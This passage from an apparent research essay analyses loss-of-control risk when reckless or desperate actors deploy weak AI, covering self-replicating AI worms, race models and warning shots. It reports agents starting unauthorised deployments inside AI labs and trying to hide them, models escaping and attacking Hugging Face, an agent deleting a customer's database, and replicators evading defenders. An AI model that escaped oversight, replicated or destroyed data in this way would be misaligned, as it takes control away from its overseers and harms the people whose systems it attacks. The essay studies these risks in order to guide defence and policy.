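*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, which breaks a similar sequence into separate techniques, lists what agents had managed to do in published tests. They could set up cryptocurrency wallets and write fraudulent emails, but they consistently failed the identity checks used by banks and similar businesses and had almost no success at building a network to control many hijacked machines. Some of these tests are more than a year old, and at least one result is out of date. The matrix reports near-zero success at making copies that can make further copies, but Qwen3.6-27B has since done this in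 Palisade's chain of four machines.

There are also reasons to give this threat a lower priority than misaligned AI inside a leading laboratory. Rogue agents would have far fewer chips than the laboratories, so they would struggle to improve as quickly. The more work they did, the more traffic and spending they would create for investigators to find. But governments that wanted to slow AI development could find it very hard to restrain agents with no offices or employees.

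METR has also studied whether frontier agents could sustain an unauthorised deployment inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), which describes METR's Frontier Risk Report, agents at all four companies could start small deployments without permission but were poor at hiding them. To survive an investigation, an agent must take many careful steps without a serious mistake, and these agents made obvious mistakes.

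That finding dates from May 2026, and frontier models have since become much better at breaking into networks. It is still good evidence that a company looking for a weaker model would catch it quickly. It is less reassuring about devices that no security team monitors, such as hijacked television boxes. The Kimwolf network reached two million devices without needing a capable AI to hide it.

### A million copies in two months

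If the number of infected devices doubles every T days, one device becomes

N = 2^(t/T)

after t days. With a doubling time of three days there are 20 doublings in 60 days, and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Three days is an illustrative figure, though it fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate for household devices. At WannaCry's early pace, 20 doublings would take 24 hours.

No worm can keep doubling indefinitely. If only K devices are vulnerable, a standard formula for the slowdown is

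N = K / [1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t/T)]

If only two million devices were vulnerable, the worm would infect about 690,000 of them in 60 days instead of a million. That is still a large outbreak, so this limit would do little to protect anyone in the first two months.

Removing copies has a much bigger effect. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days and defenders then remove a fixed share of them.

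| Share removed every three days | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,048,576 |
| 10% | About 127,000 |
| 30% | About 840 |
| 50% | 1 |

The worm dies out if defenders remove more than 50% of its copies every three days. Defenders who start late, when there are a million copies, would need about six months to clear them all if they removed 60% every three days, or less than a month if they removed 90%. If they had started on day 30, they would have faced only about 1,000 copies.

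How much harm a million copies could do depends on which computers they are on. NotPetya caused about $17,000 of damage per infected computer, which would come to $17 billion for a million office computers. The Lloyd's scenarios imply only about $2,600 each, or $2.6 billion, which is still within the bounded range. A million hijacked television boxes would be far less useful, because by Zhou and Freeman's figures they could together produce only about as much text as 20 Nvidia H100 chips.

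### Would stronger AI protect everyone else?

Defenders will usually have better AI than a desperate side. They can use it to find software flaws first, and current estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones suggest a head start of four to ten months. If a closed model finds a flaw in January and the software's maker publishes a fix in February, an open model might not find the same flaw until at least May.

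Getting people to install the fix is the slow part. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of popular software install a fix within two weeks to three months, though they lack good recent data. In this example, most computers would be safe by May. But if 400 million computers had the flaw, as many as were potentially exposed to WannaCry, 40 million would still be vulnerable. That is about 60 times as many as NotPetya infected.

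AI can write a fix faster, but it can't easily speed up installing one, which may require a hospital to restart its computers. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect better AI to raise the risk from worms in the weeks and months after a model is released. The longer-term effect is less clear, because software makers can use the same AI to remove flaws before they sell a product. In the survey, the median respondent thought that giving defenders a stronger model four months before its public release would reduce the risk, though several respondents doubted that four months was long enough.

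Defenders can also target the worm itself by watching for its failed attempts to spread and shutting down the stronger machines its copies rely on. Cloud companies can look for models that no customer has authorised. A capable AI could study a captured copy of the worm and find a kill switch like the web address that stopped WannaCry from spreading.

If all this failed, governments would have only drastic options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: shutting down the internet worldwide, disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. The first two could easily do more harm than a worm like NotPetya, so they would make sense only against an AI that threatened humanity's survival. The third would be more proportionate, but the specialised AI would have to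 enter other people's computers without permission, including those of countries at war with whoever released it.

### Why war slows the response

Defenders must first work out what they are facing. The research organisation RAND tested this in exercises where participants played senior US officials during a massive cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs. At first the players didn't know who was responsible. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's networks.

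Participants in the exercise wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many also thought that the United States currently lacked the means to deal with such an attack. The exercise assumed a very capable and widespread AI, so it doesn't show that a weak one would be equally hard to stop. Working out whom to blame would be much the same problem, though, and a war makes it worse. A country whose power grid fails during a war will suspect its enemy, but even if the worm came from that enemy, the enemy may not have intended the damage.

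The government that released the worm could clear up the confusion, since it has the original code and knows what the worm was meant to attack. But it would have to admit what it had done, and its enemy might suspect that the offer of help was another trick. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report, recommends closer international coordination for such emergencies, but countries at war with each other are unlikely to exchange security data.

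Practical problems can also delay the response. An army may refuse to disconnect an infected network that it uses to direct artillery, and its best engineers may be at the front or abroad. If the number of copies doubles every three days, a two-week delay multiplies it by about 25.

### What would make the loss of control permanent?

A worm that nobody can fully remove isn't necessarily a catastrophe. In 2008 criminals built the Conficker worm, which infected about ten million computers, but they never used it for a major attack. Weak AI agents might survive for decades on neglected devices and do little more than steal money and computing power. Such an infection would be permanent, but not severe enough to count as strict loss of control.

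A weak replicator could reach that level indirectly, if a nuclear-armed government mistook its effects for an enemy attack and retaliated. To reach it directly, the replicator would have to stop people from recovering, which is far harder than wiping their data. Maersk rebuilt its network from one surviving server, and a country can restore essential services on new computers kept offline. To prevent this, the replicator would need power over factories, armies and electricity supplies in many countries, for years, against opponents with better AI.

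However, the replicator might become more capable. When a developer publishes a stronger open model, a copy could download it and pass it on. By 2029, a worm that started with a 2026 model could be running one released that year, without having to train it.

Hardware would limit how far a spreading AI could upgrade itself by downloading better open models, because copies on household devices could run only small ones. Downloading open models also can't take the AI ahead of the frontier, so defenders would keep their lead. The AI would also face its own alignment problem, because the new model wouldn't necessarily share its aims. The new model would receive notes and instructions from its predecessor but might refuse to follow them or interpret them differently.

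Even so, survival could raise an escaped weak system's chance of causing a takeover to 1 in 500. This would happen if it had a 1 in 50 chance of surviving until open models were capable enough, and then the same 1 in 10 chance of success as an escaped frontier AI. In the earlier calculation, a 1 in 500 chance meant that the reckless user of weak AI posed as much takeover risk as the careful user of frontier AI.

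Both numbers are invented, and the second is probably too high, because defenders would have had years to prepare and would have stronger AI of their own. Much of the risk would also exist without the worm. Once anyone can download a model capable of takeover, some other reckless user may release it anyway. The worm would add to that risk by installing the model on thousands of machines without anyone deciding to do so.

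## Does one side's recklessness change how others build and use AI?

A desperate side's recklessness could make the world more or less safe even if its own AI does little harm. Rivals with much stronger AI might cut precautions to keep up, or people might see a weak system fail badly and become more careful with strong ones. The argument that reckless use is less dangerous when the AI is weak leaves out both effects.

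### A race that only the winner's safety decides

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost speed, so each team's score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' safety has no effect on the outcome.

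A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to

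s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is more than 1)

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%.

| Gap between the teams | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% |

A desperate side resembles a follower with high enmity. It makes a close race much more dangerous, but has no effect if it is far behind, because the leader can take every precaution and still win. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider enmity above 1, which would describe a government that prefers a disaster to its enemy's victory. Even that government couldn't reduce its safety below zero, so by the same reasoning the risks would be no higher than those in the last column.

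This reassurance holds only if the leader knows how far ahead it is. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by x/n, because the team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway. The gain and loss are equal at the chosen safety level. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

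If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. With two teams and μ and e still at 1, the average chance of disaster is about 67%, the same as when both capabilities are public. Not knowing the rival's capability therefore leaves the average danger unchanged in this example, but it removes the protection that a leader gets from knowing it has a large lead. During the Second World War, the United States hurried to build an atomic bomb partly for fear of a German one, although Germany was far behind.

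### What if anyone's accident can harm everyone?

A desperate side's AI can start a war or release a worm without winning the race. Suppose the leader's AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a weak rival's AI has a 2% chance. If only the winner's AI matters and the leader wins, the total risk is 10%. If either AI can cause the disaster independently, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or 11.8%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. But that actor needs an AI capable of causing the disaster, so the curse applies to bounded harm well before it applies to takeover.

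In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe, which puts both sides at risk. They find that a state far behind its rival holds back until it catches up. A follower is dangerous when it is very hostile and close enough to the leader to have a real chance of winning by neglecting safety. A government facing defeat might accept worse odds, but it would still need some reason to think the technology could help.

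Later models reach different conclusions about whether the threat of a shared disaster makes competitors more careful. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it doesn't. In a simplified version of the argument, winning is worth V, and the expected harm from a disaster is D for everyone, whoever deploys first. Racing is worth V − D and waiting is worth −D. The difference is V however large D is, so both sides race.

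Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two firms and a body of safety knowledge that grows at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of that knowledge, so the leading firm can reduce the danger by pausing. When the risk of disaster is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing its strategy.

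The two results differ because waiting achieves nothing in Tan's model, while a leader's pause makes everyone safer in Fudenberg and Koh's. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better if the desperate side is far behind. The follower always races, even in that model's cautious equilibrium, but it adds no danger until it catches up. It does limit how long the leader can pause. A follower six months behind, moving at the leader's speed before the pause, would catch up in six months. The model's two firms might then both pause to protect their future profits, but a government that expects to fall has less reason to pause because it has little future to protect.

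*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three leading laboratories in which a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories compete, it takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule, it takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption taken from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast.

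In Gan's model, a constant risk of catastrophe from reckless users of weak AI would affect these laboratories as impatience does, by making a later prize worth less. At their racing speed, the laboratories refuse a month's delay that would lower their cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and each laboratory's disregard for harm to the others together explain only 0.75 points of this. An outside risk of 0.25% a month would double that to 1.5 points, but competition with each other would still be by far the main reason to hurry.

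### Would stronger rivals drop their safeguards too?

Most desperate sides will download a finished model, so they won't be in the race to build AI, but they can still start a race in how armies use it. Suppose the stronger side's targeting system takes 2 seconds to choose a target, the weaker side's takes 10, and an officer takes 60 to approve a strike. If only the weaker side skips approval, it fires after 10 seconds, while the stronger side fires after 62. To fire first, the stronger side must cut approval to under 8 seconds.

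Here precautions take far more time than better AI saves. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this corresponds to a very low μ, meaning that capability hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to take precautions. A weak side's recklessness could therefore lead a much stronger side to stop requiring human approval for what a much more capable system does. The pressure is greatest when decisions must be made in seconds, as in air defence, and much smaller when planning next month's offensive.

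There is some experimental evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which gave one step of progress, and unsafe development, which gave 1.5 steps and a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

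In the analysis of 338 participants, an opponent's unsafe choice raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe development in the next round by 80% to 90%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The researchers hadn't planned the analyses of opponents' choices and race position in advance, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore provides tentative evidence about rivalry, but little about how generals would weigh a disaster that could kill everyone.

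The stronger side can also refuse to copy a reckless enemy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing may not serve a country's own interests because it makes opponents more likely to race. A side that is winning can hold back more easily, as the United States did in 2003 when it took away Patriot units' authority to fire.

Reducing enmity would also lower the risk. If a losing leader could expect safe exile instead of execution, an enemy victory would no longer be as bad for them as a disaster. In the two-team example with a gap of 0.3, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 70% to 40%.

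### Could an early failure be useful?

Some people argue that if AI will cause a disaster, it is better for a weak system to do so first. The world could survive the failure, and the shock might persuade governments to control stronger systems in time. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to two international treaties within about five months, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries respond to them.

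A rough calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose frontier AI has a 10% chance of taking over, and a reckless user of weak AI has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a bounded disaster. If such a disaster has a 1 in 10 chance of prompting measures that halve the frontier risk, the expected reduction is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 in 20,000

That is ten times the 1 in 200,000 chance of takeover that the reckless user added in the earlier illustration. But if the disaster is equally likely to start a race that raises the frontier risk from 10% to 15%, the benefit disappears. The calculation also leaves out everyone the disaster kills.

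*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists eight conditions that a useful warning must meet. The last column applies them to a losing side's AI.

| Condition | Meaning | In a war |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Desperation makes failures more likely |
| Timely | People can still prevent something worse | Weak AI may fail early enough |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Armies may hide the evidence |
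| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Armies adopt AI gradually |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | People expect terrible accidents in war |
| Attribution | People connect it with AI | They may blame the enemy |
| Backlash | People want to restrain AI development | They may want better weapons |
| Response available | A workable policy is ready | Enemies are unlikely to agree on one |

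The first two conditions support the case for early failures of weak AI, but the other six are much harder to meet in a war.

### Why people may miss the warning

An AI system's weakness can obscure the lesson of its failures. If a crude drone system destroys buses full of refugees, its makers can blame the system's poor vision and offer a more capable one. A retreating army is unlikely to run the tests that would show whether poor vision was the cause.

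*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster is a warning only to people who already understand what it would mean. A comment on the post quotes the writer Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact", because one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug.

Military successes can also draw attention away from the failures. The LessWrong post reports that Ukraine's armed forces captured a position in April 2026 using only unmanned machines, and credited robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 percent. A public that sees machines destroyed instead of soldiers killed may want more of those machines, even after a serious accident.

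The reaction to an event may depend more on how it disrupts ordinary life than on how sophisticated it is. A 2015 cyberattack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression abroad. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which shut its pipeline as a result. The attack did no physical damage but caused fuel shortages, panic buying and a response from the White House. A failure in a distant war might attract even less attention than the Ukrainian blackout.

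Supporters of strict monitoring add that a warning can come without a disaster, because developers can catch an AI trying to escape and publish the evidence. Sceptics reply that companies may keep such evidence to themselves, and that regulation usually follows public accidents. A desperate side that has stopped monitoring its AI will not have such evidence to publish.

### How did governments and companies respond in 2025 and 2026?

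In 2025 the usual response to an AI incident was to fix the immediate problem, as Replit did after its agent deleted a customer's database. When Anthropic found that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude in a largely automated spying campaign, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. Because that campaign was misuse, it was a warning about what AI can do rather than about whether it obeys.

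The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much clearer case of misalignment. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly known case in which AI acting outside its developer's intentions chose a target and carried out an entire attack. The models escaped around 9 July and attacked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't find evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, after Hugging Face had stopped the attack and announced it.

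Several people drew the lesson that supporters of early warnings hope for. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, reports that two members of Congress quickly proposed letting the government order companies to shut down dangerous models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others called for an investigation with independent auditors, writing that they could not have asked for "a clearer warning shot". Anthropic checked its old records for similar incidents. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

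Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* that President Trump said the government was looking at controls but did not want to fall behind China. Hugging Face complained that restrictions on the best closed models had hindered its defence, which is an argument for loosening them for defenders. Covino and colleagues think the incident was probably too small to trigger mandatory reporting under state laws in California, Illinois and New York, so the public still depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

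On 29 September, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Extra safety work could still help, but in Gan's model it helps much less than a common limit on research. Making every laboratory devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, whereas the chance under a common limit is 4.1%.

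The government had moved faster in June, when it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. It imposed export restrictions on that model and on Fable 5, and Anthropic took both offline, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). The two cases suggest that fear of a foreign rival can produce quicker action than evidence of misalignment, although the government may also have had clearer legal powers over exports than over accidents. If an enemy's AI failed during a war, governments would have both the fear and the evidence, and they might respond to the rival by building stronger AI of their own.
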